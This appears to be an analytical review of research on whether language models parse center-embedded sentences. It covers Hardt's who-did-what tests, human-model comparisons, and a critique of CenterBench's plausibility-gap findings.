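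The illusion does not affect speakers of every language, even though limited memory should affect them all. Vasishth and colleagues (2010) found in a series of reading-time experiments that leaving out the middle verb made center-embedded sentences easier to read in English and harder in German. They attributed the difference to German word order. German subordinate clauses regularly end with their verb, so German readers have much more practice waiting for several verbs at once.

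In 2016 Frank, Trompenaars and Vasishth reported that Dutch speakers did not experience the illusion in Dutch, but that Dutch and German speakers did when they read English. The size of people's memories can't easily explain why the same people behaved differently in different languages. The researchers also trained a recurrent network on both Dutch and English, and its predictions reproduced the difference between the two languages. The network was tiny by present standards, but it showed that learning to predict words can be enough to produce the illusion in one language and avoid it in another. A language model that accepts an English sentence with a missing verb may therefore have learned what English readers learn.

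Comparing probabilities is also less reliable for these sentences than for agreement, because the complete and incomplete versions differ in length and every additional word adds surprisal. For example, "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired was stolen", a shortened version of another of their examples, is missing "won" after "hired". Suppose "won" adds 10 bits to the complete sentence. Suppose also that the model has kept track of the subjects, so the full stop has 6 bits more surprisal in the incomplete sentence, where one subject still has no verb. If the other surprisals are equal, the incomplete sentence has 4 bits less total surprisal. The comparison then counts as a failure, although the model detected the missing verb.

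The theory from Hu and colleagues' 2025 paper may not hold for such sentences either. It assumes that the chance of an error is about the same for every message, and a footnote mentions triple center embedding as a possible exception. If people who attempt a deeply nested sentence leave out a verb more often than not, an accurate predictor should give the incomplete version the higher probability.

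A better test would compare two sentences of equal length, one missing its middle verb and the other missing its last verb. Both are ungrammatical, but English readers usually miss only the first error. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) makes the same kind of comparison for other illusions. It counts a model as tricked if the misleading sentence has a lower surprisal than an unacceptable sentence that does not mislead people.

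In *Evaluating the Linguistic Competence of Large Language Models*, Mengkai Wang (2025) measured the surprisal of GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 2 on center-embedded sentences. Both models distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences on the whole, but their surprisals did not fall into two separate groups as native speakers' judgments did. Wang concludes that the models confuse rare constructions with ungrammatical ones. The overlap is weak evidence for this, because surprisals would overlap even in a model that distinguished rare from ungrammatical constructions, as they do in the example of the dog and the botanist. The overall difference in surprisal between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences is some evidence that the models are sensitive to nested structure, but it does not show whether they can match each subject with its verb.

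## Whether models can say who did what in nested sentences

Asking a model about sentences with interchangeable participants directly tests whether it can identify who did what to whom. Agreement tests and grammaticality judgments do not measure this ability.

Hardt built sentences of this kind from seven nouns for people and five verbs that could apply to any two of them. One of his depth-2 examples is:

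- The teacher the student the driver saw hit is happy.

Here the driver saw the student, and the student hit the teacher. In late 2024 Hardt tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 on such sentences at depths 1 to 4, with 200 sentences in each setting. Some of his prompts contained solved examples, always at the same depth as the test sentence.

### Two nouns to the left of the verb

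In the first test, Hardt asked about the innermost clause ("Who saw who?"). In the second, he asked about the next clause out ("Who hit who?"). In the third, he repeated the second question but varied the length of the noun phrases. The table shows some of GPT-4's scores, in percent.

| Question | Examples in the prompt | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innermost clause | 0 | 50 | 38.5 | 19.5 |
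| Innermost clause | 5 | 100 | 90 | 84.5 |
| Next clause out | 0 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Next clause out | 5 | 90.5 | 98 | 41 |
| Next clause out | 20 | 100 | 100 | 43.5 |
| Next clause out | 25 | 99.5 | 100 | 84 |
| Next clause out | 30 | 99.5 | 100 | 69 |
| Next clause out, varied lengths | 5 | 99.5 | 74 | 26 |
| Next clause out, varied lengths | 15 | 95 | 100 | 63.5 |
| Next clause out, varied lengths | 20 | 87 | 99 | 60 |

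A model could reach the 84.5 percent score at depth 4 without parsing the sentence. The subject of the innermost verb is always the noun just before it, and the object is the noun before that, so taking the two nouns to the left of the verb gives the right answer at any depth.

The same shortcut fails for the next clause out, where it gives "the driver hit the student". To find the correct subject of "hit", a model has to skip both "saw" and "the driver".

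Without examples, GPT-4 could not identify who did what in nested sentences. If the nouns are all different, picking two at random gives the right answer one time in six at depth 2, one in 12 at depth 3 and one in 20 at depth 4. GPT-4 was at chance at depth 2 and below chance at depths 3 and 4, so it was making some systematic mistake. Hardt inspected ten errors at each depth. Both nouns were wrong in nine errors at depth 2 and eight at depth 3, which is what the shortcut would produce. At depth 4, GPT-4 usually had the right object and the wrong subject, which the shortcut does not explain.

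With examples in the prompt, GPT-4 answered almost perfectly at depths 2 and 3. It scored 84 percent at depth 4 with 25 examples, but this result is less reliable because prompts with 20 and 30 examples gave much lower scores.

In the second test, a model could still have learned from the examples how many words to count back. Every noun phrase had two words, so the subject of "hit" was always four words back and the object six words back, whatever the depth. Hardt removed this shortcut in the third test by including longer phrases such as "the happy teacher" and "the short boy". GPT-4 was evidently not counting words, because it still answered every question correctly at depth 3 with 15 examples, and at depth 4 with 20 examples it did better than it had with noun phrases of equal length.

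The model might have been counting nouns, though. In all of Hardt's sentences, every noun comes before every verb, so the subject of the second verb is the second noun back and its object is the third. Counting nouns therefore gives the same answers as the stack. A test to distinguish the two would need sentences of mixed structure, such as "The teacher the student who hit the driver saw left". There the driver is the nearest noun to "saw", but the student is its subject.

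### What the examples contributed

Hardt thinks that GPT-4 may have learned the unlimited grammar that linguists attribute to people, and that it has milder performance limits than people do. On this account, the examples only helped GPT-4 understand the task. He calls the evidence "far from conclusive".

Some of Hardt's results fit this account badly. A limit on memory should not make depth 2 harder than depth 3, but in one setting with varied noun phrases, GPT-4 scored 87 percent at depth 2 and 99 percent at depth 3. Examples also didn't help every model. With no examples, the larger Llama model scored 45.5 percent on the innermost clause at depth 4, more than twice GPT-4's score, but it scored only 9.5 percent with five. Unlike Lampinen, Hardt didn't try examples without nesting, so his results cannot show how much GPT-4 learned from the nested examples themselves.

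Hardt's scoring complicates the comparison between models because an answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected string exactly. A correct parse in the wrong format counted as an error. The smaller Llama model scored 0.5 percent even at depth 1, where putting the two nouns in random order would score 50 percent, so it probably gave its answers in the wrong format. Format does not explain GPT-4's failures, because GPT-4 scored 100 percent at depth 1 without examples and the errors Hardt inspected contained wrong nouns.

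In a fourth test, he asked GPT-4 whether sentences were grammatical. Half were complete and half lacked a verb, as in "The teacher the student the driver saw is happy". With no examples, GPT-4 scored 40.5 percent at depth 2, so it must have accepted incomplete sentences 19 percentage points more often than complete ones, much as English readers do in the missing-verb illusion. With ten examples, it scored 83.5 percent at depth 2, 66.5 percent at depth 3 and 59 percent at depth 4. The depth 4 score is only slightly better than guessing, although comparing the number of nouns with the number of verbs would have been enough to answer every item correctly.

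To compare models with people, Hardt informally surveyed nine people, who each answered questions about four sentences at each depth from 1 to 3. They were right 88.9 percent of the time at depth 1, 61.1 percent at depth 2 and 52.8 percent at depth 3. These figures are rough, since there were only 36 answers per depth. GPT-4, given no examples, scored lower on the innermost clause, with 50 percent at depth 2 and 38.5 percent at depth 3.

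### People and 31 models on the same questions

A much larger comparison comes from Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*. They gave people and 31 models the same comprehension questions about seven structures that people find hard. One of the structures was center embedding at depth 2:

- The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat.

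The question was "Who did the student like?", and the correct answer was "the teacher". The models received a few solved examples, but none went beyond depth 1, so the models could not simply copy the pattern.

Each sentence had a matched baseline that described the same events without the difficult structure. For the sentence above, the baseline was the right-branching "The student liked the teacher that called the man that sat". A model that fails only on the nested version has trouble with the nesting, while one that fails on both may have trouble with the question or the answer format.

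The human participants were native English speakers. They read one word at a time, each shown for 0.4 seconds and followed by a 0.1-second blank, and could not look back. They then had five seconds to answer, and late answers counted as wrong. Each person saw only one test sentence, so they could not improve with practice. They answered correctly 32.3 percent of the time on the center-embedded sentences.

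The strongest models did far better, as this selection shows. Scores are percentages, and the last column applies only to models with an adjustable reasoning mode.

| Model | Center-embedded | Baseline | Center-embedded, with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98 | 95 | 98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 88 | |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 88 | 80 | |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 55 | 89 | 88 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 49 | 89 | 84 |
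| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 33 | 83 | |
| DeepSeek (distilled), 7 billion | 25 | 85 | 86 |
| Gemma 3 (instruction-tuned), 27 billion | 14 | 22 | |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did at least as well on the center-embedded sentences as on the baselines. Most of the small models could identify who did what when the clauses were right-branching but not when they were nested. The Gemma model is an exception, and its low score on the baselines suggests a problem with the way it answered.

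But all the questions about center embedding concerned the innermost clause. In the example, the noun before "that the student" names the person the student liked. Hardt's first shortcut would therefore have worked on every item. The results are good evidence that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 can interpret the innermost clause of a depth-2 sentence, but they don't show whether these models connect the outer nouns to their verbs.

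Switching on Qwen3's reasoning mode, which leaves its parameters unchanged, raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 49 to 84 percent. By Miller and Chomsky's standard, at least some of its errors without reasoning were therefore errors of performance. More working space did not always help, and the smallest Qwen3 model's score fell from 52 to 25 percent. Amouyal and colleagues ran each item only once with reasoning but eight times without it, so the exact differences are uncertain.

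### Sentences that invite a wrong first parse

Four of the seven structures were garden-path sentences, which readers tend to misread at first. In "The chef hired last month worked overtime", for example, the chef initially seems to have hired someone. GPT-5 scored 46.8 percent on the garden-path sentences at low reasoning effort, while people scored 25.8 percent. At high effort, GPT-5 scored nearly 89 percent.

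Part of the low score probably comes from the questions. After "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the question was "Did the man hunt the deer?", and only "no" counted as correct. Readers could reasonably guess that he hunted the deer, though the sentence doesn't state this. Even on the unambiguous baseline, "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", people were right only 19.1 percent of the time, and GPT-5 at low effort was right 27 percent of the time. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* (2026) re-examined another comparison between people and models and found that both people and weaker models had particular trouble with questions that invited potentially appropriate inferences.

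Other garden-path sentences did mislead GPT-5. It scored 65 percent on sentences like the one about the chef, compared with 98 percent on the baseline "The chef which was hired last month worked overtime". It could misread a short sentence without difficult nesting, even though it answered nearly every question about center-embedded sentences correctly.

### One sentence and fifteen learners

A small study in the journal *F1000Research* reached the opposite conclusion about people and models. Shormani (2025), in *Non-native speakers of English or ChatGPT*, concluded that the human brain is "still far ahead" of large language models. He used a single sentence:

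- The man that the soldier that the thief slapped deceived died.

He sent it by WhatsApp to 15 advanced learners of English whose first language is Arabic, and gave them 24 hours to write what the man, the soldier and the thief each did. He put the same question to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5.

By his count, the learners gave 33 correct answers out of 45, and ten of the fifteen got all three right. ChatGPT got one right. It answered that the man died, but also that the soldier slapped the thief and that the thief was involved in deceiving the man. One of the learners mixed up the soldier and the thief in the same way. (Shormani also marked another learner wrong for answering that the thief slapped someone, which is correct.)

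Testing a model once on one sentence can show that it failed that time, but not how often it fails, because it may answer differently the next time or do better with other words. Shormani justified using one sentence by arguing that a person or model that errs on it will make the same errors on similar sentences, but a study would have to test that. Hardt's larger sample suggests that the failure was typical of GPT-3.5, which scored 35.5 percent on the innermost clause at depth 2 without examples. It provides little evidence about GPT-4.1 or later models.

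The learners' answers are more informative. They did much better than the native speakers in the experiment by Amouyal and colleagues, although they had to assign all three verbs. The most obvious reason is that the learners could reread the sentence for as long as they liked, though the questions and scoring also differed. This fits Miller and Chomsky's claim that people know the rule but lack the memory to apply it. It also means that the native speakers' 32.3 percent is partly due to a display that did not give them access to the whole sentence, which every model had.

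### Working memory as an explanation

Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that strong models handle center embedding well because it strains working memory, which models have more of than people do. Garden-path sentences instead require the reader to discard a wrong interpretation. The researchers leave testing this conjecture to later experiments.

*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) makes a similar case about reading. People forget earlier words, but a transformer's record of them does not fade. At the main verb of a deeply embedded sentence, people slow down more than the models' probabilities predict. Researchers have reduced this mismatch by giving less weight to common words, which people are less likely to retain.

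*STRUCTURALCOST* (2026), a newer dataset of reading times, supports the same conclusion. Its sentences keep the main subject and verb constant and vary the distance between them. People take longer to read the verb as the distance grows, and syntactic depth adds a delay that distance alone doesn't explain. Existing language models only partly reproduce this pattern.

These results support the idea that people and models differ in memory, but better memory can't fully explain the models' success. The Llama model with 1 billion parameters can also attend to every word of an eleven-word sentence, yet it was right only 33 percent of the time. Small and large models must therefore differ at least partly in how they select the right noun from those available.

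An experiment on a simpler task supports this distinction. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested three families of models on the N-back task, in which the model reads a series of letters and decides whether the current one matches the letter *N* positions earlier. Models make more errors as *N* increases, as people do, and tend to be misled by a matching letter in a neighboring position.

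Gong examined the attention heads, the components that direct the models' attention, in this task. When a model missed a match, these heads had usually attended to the right letter. Making the attention more precise hardly helped, but suppressing the identity of the other letters improved performance in nearly every condition. The other letters had interfered with the decision even though the models had found the right one. Three similar nouns in a nested sentence could interfere with each other in the same way, but nobody seems to have tested this.

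Another way to test the conjecture is to leave a model less capacity to process the sentence. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) inserted addition problems between the words of short sentences without center-embedding, such as "The cocktail blended the bartender". The model had to solve the problems and then answer a question about the sentence. To separate the effect of the extra work from that of the interrupted text, they also ran a version in which the model could ignore the problems.

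Solving the sums made GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini rely more on plausibility, as people tend to do under a heavy load. The effect was small in the two reasoning models, which stayed close to 100 percent accuracy. In the other four models, including GPT-4.1, ignoring the sums did about as much harm as solving them, so the numbers may have distracted those models rather than overloaded their memory. The experiment supports a human-like limit in only some models, and a version with center-embedded sentences would test the conjecture more directly. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2026) compares plausible and implausible versions of such sentences, but without the sums.

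### Tests of newer models

No published tests seem to measure whether the leading models released in 2026 understand center-embedded sentences. The closest comprehension test, in *Slot Machines* (2026), uses simpler grammar. Models answered questions about sentences that required them to attach information about two entities to the same token. The task is trivial for people, but several large models often failed, including DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently.

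The researchers supplied the start of each answer, so the models had to name the right entity immediately. Most models were nearly perfect in the control conditions. The failures are further evidence that a model can have all the words of a short sentence available and still confuse who did what.

*HypotaxBench* (2026) tests writing instead of reading. It asks 27 models to write the most deeply nested grammatical sentence they can, and compares the results with sentences by Henry James, Virginia Woolf and five other authors. An automatic parser measures the depth, and a Claude model checks that the sentence is coherent. The score covers all kinds of subordinate clauses, so a model could rank first with a long right-branching sentence that has no clause between a subject and its verb.

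### Nested clauses in models' own prose

Recent models also use structures that people find hard in their ordinary writing. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from nine leading or nearly leading models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Among other features, they counted object relative clauses without "that", as in "the cat the dog chased". In conversation, most of the models used these clauses more often than people do in film and television subtitles, and most put more distance between grammatically related words.

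Subtitles are an imperfect match for a chat with an assistant, so Clark and colleagues added a second comparison. They machine-translated each of the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but replaces the wording. The originals contained more object relatives without "that" than the paraphrases did, and fewer with it. The models apparently tend to leave out the optional word, which Zwicky considers a useful marker of structure.

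Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code is responsible, because it rewards correct answers and favors short ones whether or not they are easy to read. As a demonstration, they trained a small Qwen model to turn descriptions of events into sentences. The model earned a reward for a correct sentence, minus a penalty λ for each token. "The book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote" are equally correct, but the first is one token shorter.

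In some runs, a second setting, β, discouraged the model from drifting away from its original predictions. If training reaches its optimum, the odds of choosing the shorter version increase by a factor of

e^(λΔ/β)

where Δ is the number of tokens saved. With λ = 0.1 and β = 0.04, saving one token multiplies the odds by about 12. Without β there is no such limit, and the model left out "that" over 98 percent of the time at every penalty they tried. The habit spread to phrases that were not part of the training, such as "sure the door was locked", but mostly not to unrelated constructions.

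The experiment shows that a length penalty can produce this habit, though Clark and colleagues could not observe the training of the commercial models. Using object relatives often also does not mean using center embedding often. Nearly all the examples they print from models come at the end of another clause instead of interrupting it, as in "the papercut people feel day-to-day". The trend can also reverse, as when Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features.

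## Whether models follow structure or guess from meaning

Hardt kept world knowledge out of his tests by writing about people who could all plausibly see or hit one another. Other researchers have deliberately used world knowledge by comparing sentences about likely events, such as a dog chasing a cat, with sentences of the same structure about unlikely ones. A model that does much worse on the unlikely events may have been relying on which events are likely instead of using the sentence's structure to determine who chased whom.

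### Swapping the verbs

Wilcox, Levy and Futrell (2019), in *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models*, measured surprisal in pairs of sentences such as these:

- The diamond that the thief stole glittered.
- The diamond that the thief glittered stole.

They wrote 40 items of this kind and calculated how much swapping the two verbs raised their combined surprisal. To prefer the correct order, a model must use both structure and meaning. If it has learned that thieves steal and diamonds glitter but ignores the order of the verbs, it will assign both sentences the same probability. If it has learned that the inner subject's verb comes first, it still needs to have learned which verb suits a thief.

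A model that predicts each word from counts of short word sequences preferred "The thief stole" and "The diamond glittered" to the reverse pairings, but it showed no reliable preference in the nested sentences. Two recurrent networks and an early transformer also preferred the correct order in the nested sentences. Their preference survived when a phrase such as "in the black mask" separated "thief" from its verb, but its strength depended on the particular words. Wilcox and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned something like a stack.

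Most of the effect came from the second verb, which complicates that conclusion. After "The diamond that the thief", the networks gave "stole" and "glittered" equal probability, whereas a model using a stack would have had "thief" on top and favored "stole". They showed a preference only at the next word, where "glittered" was much more likely after "stole" than "stole" was after "glittered". The networks may have been keeping track of "diamond". But "The diamond that the thief glittered" is already odd, because "glittered" cannot take the diamond as its object, and a model might predict a preposition next instead of another verb. That prediction would still require grammatical knowledge, but it would not require matching two subjects with two verbs.

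*A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) included these items among its 34 sets of grammatical tests, and they are also in SyntaxGym, an online collection of such tests. A model passes the item beginning "The painting that the artist" if it gives "painted deteriorated" a higher probability than "deteriorated painted" as the next words. Random guessing would be right half the time. GPT-2 XL's average score was nearly perfect across five sets of tests, one of them on center embedding. Inserting extra words, such as "who lived long ago" after "the artist", did not lower its average.

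The same model had fallen below chance on the inner verb when Lakretz and colleagues added three words to a nested sentence. Only the grammatical number of the nouns identified the right verb form in their test, but in this one the model could also use the fact that artists paint. Meaning may therefore have contributed a good deal to the high score, though that score is an average over five kinds of test and could hide a weaker result on center embedding.

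In all these items, the grammatical order is also the plausible one, so they cannot show what a model does when structure and meaning conflict. They also include no embedding deeper than depth 1.

### CenterBench

Madhusudan and colleagues designed their benchmark, CenterBench, to create that conflict at depths 1 to 6. It has 30 plausible and 30 implausible sentences at each depth, 360 in all. In every sentence, all the nouns come before all the verbs, and "that" introduces each embedded clause.

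GPT-4 wrote the plausible sentences and the researchers corrected them. One at depth 2 is "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over". For the implausible ones, they used a Claude model to list typical actions for animals, occupations and vehicles. A program then picked nouns at random from one of these categories and gave each noun an action typical of the next noun in the sentence, with the last noun taking an action from the first. Given a doctor, a police officer and a lawyer, it could produce:

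- The doctor that the police officer that the lawyer examined cross-examined patrolled.

Here the lawyer examined the police officer, the police officer cross-examined the doctor, and the doctor patrolled.

The benchmark has 9,720 questions, six about each noun. The table lists all the questions for "The dog that the mailman startled barked", with the expected answers.

| Difficulty | About the dog | Answer | About the mailman | Answer |
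|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | What did the dog do? | bark | What did the mailman do? | startle the dog |
| Easy | Who startled the dog? | the mailman | What was affected by the mailman? | the dog |
| Medium | How many distinct entities are in the sentence? | 2 | (the same question) | 2 |
| Medium | What did the entity that was startled do? | barked | What did the entity acted upon by the mailman do? | barked |
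| Hard | What series of events led to the dog's action? | the mailman startling the dog | What series of events led to the mailman's action? | no prior events |
| Hard | What is the consequence of the dog's involvement? | none | What is the consequence of the mailman's involvement? | the dog barked |

Madhusudan and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without reasoning mode, and compared DeepSeek-V3 with a separate reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Without reasoning, average accuracy across all questions fell from about 80 percent at depth 1 to between 24 and 52 percent at depth 6, depending on the model and on whether the sentences were plausible.

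### The plausibility gap on easy questions

The plausibility gap is a model's accuracy on the plausible sentences minus its accuracy on the implausible ones. On the easy questions, the gap grew quickly with depth, as this table shows in percentage points.

| Depth | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude with reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini with reasoning | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
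| 1 | 3.8 | 0.8 | −1.1 | −8.3 | 4.3 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 23.4 | 0.6 | 13.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 17.2 | 4.5 | 27.5 | 3.7 | 19.5 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 34.0 | 4.0 | 32.9 | 16.3 | 25.8 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 32.9 | 6.4 | 30.1 | 15.8 | 27.7 | 21.9 |
| 6 | 37.9 | 2.7 | 21.9 | 10.1 | 25.5 | 20.7 |

At depth 6, Claude without reasoning answered 80.9 percent of the easy questions correctly for plausible sentences but only 43.0 percent for implausible ones. With reasoning, it scored 94.6 percent on plausible sentences and 91.9 percent on implausible ones. It could therefore recover the structure of a sentence with seven nouns and seven verbs, even when the meaning suggested a wrong answer, if it could write out the steps. By Miller and Chomsky's standard, most of its errors without reasoning were errors of performance.

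*Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2024) notes that people can return to a sentence and process it deeply after a shallow first reading, and argues that the systematic errors of language models have no comparable explanation. The study tested older models, though, and Claude's improvement with reasoning looks much like a second, deeper reading.

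Reasoning helped the other models less. DeepSeek-R1 still had a gap of more than 20 points at depths 5 and 6, though it was far more accurate than DeepSeek-V3 on both kinds of sentence.

Reasoning mode had the opposite effect on the medium questions. At depth 6, Claude's gap was slightly negative without reasoning and 13.1 points with it. Even at depth 1, reasoning lowered accuracy on implausible sentences from 95.0 to 82.5 percent for Claude and from 100 to 80 percent for Gemini. Parsing difficulty is very unlikely to explain these drops, since both models had little trouble with the easy questions at depth 1.

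The counting question may be responsible. Many of the typical actions include a noun, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". A model that reasons carefully about what counts as an entity might include the mail and answer 3 instead of the expected 2. The published scores combine counting with the other medium question, so they cannot confirm this explanation.

No one seems to have published a replication of CenterBench or results for newer models. GPT-5's near-perfect score in the study by Amouyal and colleagues suggests that recent models would do better, but that study stopped at depth 2 and did not test sentences whose structure conflicts with their most plausible meaning.

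### The reported median of 26.8 points

Madhusudan and colleagues report a median gap of 26.8 points for Claude without reasoning, the most prominent number in their article. They describe it as the median of 36 gaps, one for each combination of six depths and six question types. Their detailed scores make that description very unlikely to be correct. The scores give 18 gaps for Claude, each covering two question types, with a median of about 2.5 points and an average of about 8.

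The caption of one figure suggests that 26.8 is the difference between the median plausible and implausible scores, rather than the median gap between paired scores. These can be very different. Suppose a model scores 20, 60 and 90 percent on three plausible tests, and 20, 30 and 88 percent on the implausible versions. The gaps are 0, 30 and 2 points, so the median gap is 2 points. But the median scores are 60 and 30 percent, which differ by 30 points.

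The 26.8-point gap is therefore not typical of Claude's results. The article reports an average gap of just over 9 points at depth 6 across all three models and all the questions, but its detailed scores give an average of about 11.

### Where meaning made little difference

The accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences varied widely by question type. Without reasoning, the models' accuracy on "What did X do?" was 78.8 percent for plausible sentences and 51.2 percent for implausible ones, a gap of 27.6 points. The gap was 15.1 points for "Who did this to X?", 5.0 for counting questions, and only 1.8 for questions like "What did the entity that was startled do?"

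That last gap is surprisingly small, since a model has to find what a particular noun did, just as it does for "What did X do?", where the gap was largest. One difference is that these questions usually have a shortcut, which is to answer with the verb right after the one in the question. The shortcut works equally well for both kinds of sentence. In "the truck hit bumped fell over", for example, whatever was hit also bumped something, because the verbs are ordered from the innermost clause outward. But the models cannot have used this shortcut consistently, because they answered fewer than half of these questions correctly.

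"Who did this to X?" has a similar shortcut, since the answer is usually the next noun after X. "What did X do?" has a shortcut only for the innermost noun, whose verb comes right after it. For the other nouns, a model has to match nouns to verbs in reverse order or guess from meaning. The gap is largest on the questions that most require this matching. This is some of the better evidence in CenterBench that the models were guessing from meaning instead.

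For questions about consequences, the gap was reversed, and the models answered 14.8 percent correctly for plausible sentences and 20.4 percent for implausible ones. Madhusudan and colleagues think familiar associations misled the models about the actual chain of events. But the expected answer for the first noun in every sentence is "none", so a model that always answered "none" would be right at least 22 percent of the time. Both scores are lower than that, so the small difference between them is weak evidence about how the models parse sentences.

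Some of the hard questions also have debatable answers. In "The cat that the mouse evaded pounced", the clause about the mouse identifies the cat without stating why it pounced, but the benchmark's correct answer treats the mouse's escape as the cause. A model could parse the sentence perfectly and give a different answer. This probably explains why Claude scored only 44.5 percent on hard questions about plausible sentences at depth 1, compared with 99.2 percent on the easy ones.

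### Why a gap need not mean that a model ignores structure

Madhusudan and colleagues reason that a model that analyzed structure would do equally well on both kinds of sentence, so a growing gap means the model is abandoning structure for meaning. But the gap would also grow if a model always tried to parse the sentence, failed more often as nesting deepened, and guessed from meaning only when parsing failed.

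Suppose a model parses a sentence successfully with probability *s*, and that when it fails, a guess from meaning is right with probability *g* if the sentence is plausible and never right if it is implausible. Then

accuracy on plausible sentences = *s* + (1 − *s*)*g*

accuracy on implausible sentences = *s*

and the gap is (1 − *s*)*g*. Applied to Claude's easy questions, this gives a failure rate of 18 percent at depth 2 and 57 percent at depth 6, about three times as high. Over the same range, *g* rises from 0.36 to 0.66, which is less than double. On this account, the gap widened more because parsing failed more often than because meaning became a better guide. The calculation is only as good as its assumptions, but it shows that the same scores fit a model that uses structure whenever it can.

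The assumption that guesses fail on implausible sentences is reasonable because of how the program swapped the verbs. In the sentence about the doctor, the doctor does the patrolling, which is the police officer's usual action, so a model that guesses from meaning will say that the police officer patrolled. The gap therefore combines the help that meaning gives on plausible sentences with the harm it does on implausible ones. Sentences like Hardt's, with interchangeable people, would provide a neutral baseline for separating the two effects.

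A plausibility gap can also arise when a model parses the sentence correctly but the right answer is improbable. McCoy and colleagues found in "Embers of Autoregression" that GPT-4 made more errors when the correct output was improbable, and "orbit the ambulance" is a very improbable answer to a question about what a bicycle did.

The two sets use the same template but differ in wording as well as plausibility, and the implausible sentences often have stranger verbs. One implausible depth-3 sentence has the nouns "skunk", "lion", "bat" and "elephant", in that order, and the verbs "sprayed at trumpeted at echolocated roared".

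The lion is meant to have echolocated the skunk, but "echolocate" usually takes no object. A reader who doesn't expect an object cannot complete the clause, so the sentence will seem ungrammatical as well as odd. Another sentence includes the sequence "paddled toward scavenged from dive-bombed basked toward neighed". Such strings of verbs and prepositions are probably harder to parse than "chased startled pecked nudged rolled", which comes from a plausible sentence of the same depth.

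Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure changes how strongly the words are associated as well as how plausible the events are. They regard word association as part of a sentence's plausibility. They considered keeping the nouns and giving them unlikely actions, but found it too hard to think of enough suitable verbs.

Rearranging the nouns would avoid that problem in many cases. "The truck that the car that the bicycle hit bumped fell over" has the same words as the original sentence about the bicycle, with every verb in the same place, but describes less likely events. A difference in performance between two such versions would be much easier to attribute to meaning.

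The scoring may have added slightly to the gap. The researchers checked the automatic scores for the plausible sentences by hand and corrected the 1.05 percent that were wrong, mostly cases where a model had given a correct but incomplete answer to "What did X do?". They don't report checking all the answers about implausible sentences. Even if all the errors were on that question type, they would make up only about 6 percent of its answers, so the corrections cannot explain most of the 27.6-point gap.

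### What the models wrote while reasoning

Madhusudan and colleagues also examined the intermediate steps the models wrote in reasoning mode. One depth-6 sentence about vehicles ended with the verbs "sailed past towed lane-split past orbited cycled around blared the siren at whistled". Asked what the bicycle did, Gemini answered that it "cycled around", reasoning in its written steps that this made sense. The correct answer was that the bicycle orbited the ambulance. For a plausible sentence of the same depth, Gemini correctly answered that a hawk tracked a snake.

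This is the clearest example of meaning overriding structure, but the design of the sentences makes such errors ambiguous. Each noun is paired with an action typical of the next noun, so a model that is off by one position when matching verbs to nouns will often produce the usual pairings. "Cycled around" comes immediately after "orbited", so Gemini might have slipped by one verb and then kept the result because it was plausible.

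Another example comes from a depth-4 sentence that lists, in order, a waiter, a mailman, a teacher, a police officer and a photographer, followed by the verbs "seated photographed read rights to lectured to delivered mail".

The question was who read rights to the mailman, and the expected answer was the teacher. Gemini gave no answer, which Madhusudan and colleagues interpret as a refusal to report an implausible event. Its written steps suggest a simpler explanation. It took "seated" to mean that the photographer was sitting down, and concluded that the photographer photographed the police officer, the police officer read rights to the teacher, and the teacher lectured the mailman. Each action fits the job of the person doing it. On that reading nobody read rights to the mailman, so giving no answer was consistent with Gemini's mistaken parse.

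Claude and DeepSeek-R1 both answered this question correctly. Claude listed who did what from the innermost clause outward, expressed doubt about the list, and worked through the sentence again, using 601 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 used 3,498 tokens and at one point concluded that the sentence did not contain the answer.

The article also describes the models as overthinking a simple question, how many distinct entities there are in "The lawyer that the judge that the mayor appointed questioned prepared his case". The benchmark's answer is 3, but all the reasoning models answered 4 because they counted the case. This is better evidence of a vague question than of poor reasoning, since "entities" can reasonably include the case and the article's own discussion calls 4 the correct answer.

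### How much people rely on meaning

Madhusudan and colleagues contrast the models with people, whose results varied "unpredictably" with depth. They tested 24 volunteers on eight sentences, one plausible and one implausible at each depth from 1 to 4. Three people read each sentence and each answered six questions about one of its nouns, giving 18 answers per sentence. On plausible sentences, accuracy was 83 percent at depth 1, 67 percent at depth 2, 39 percent at depth 3 and 72 percent at depth 4. People are unlikely to find depth 4 easier than depth 2, so the rise at depth 4 probably reflects the particular sentences and volunteers. There are too few answers to show that people and models use meaning differently.

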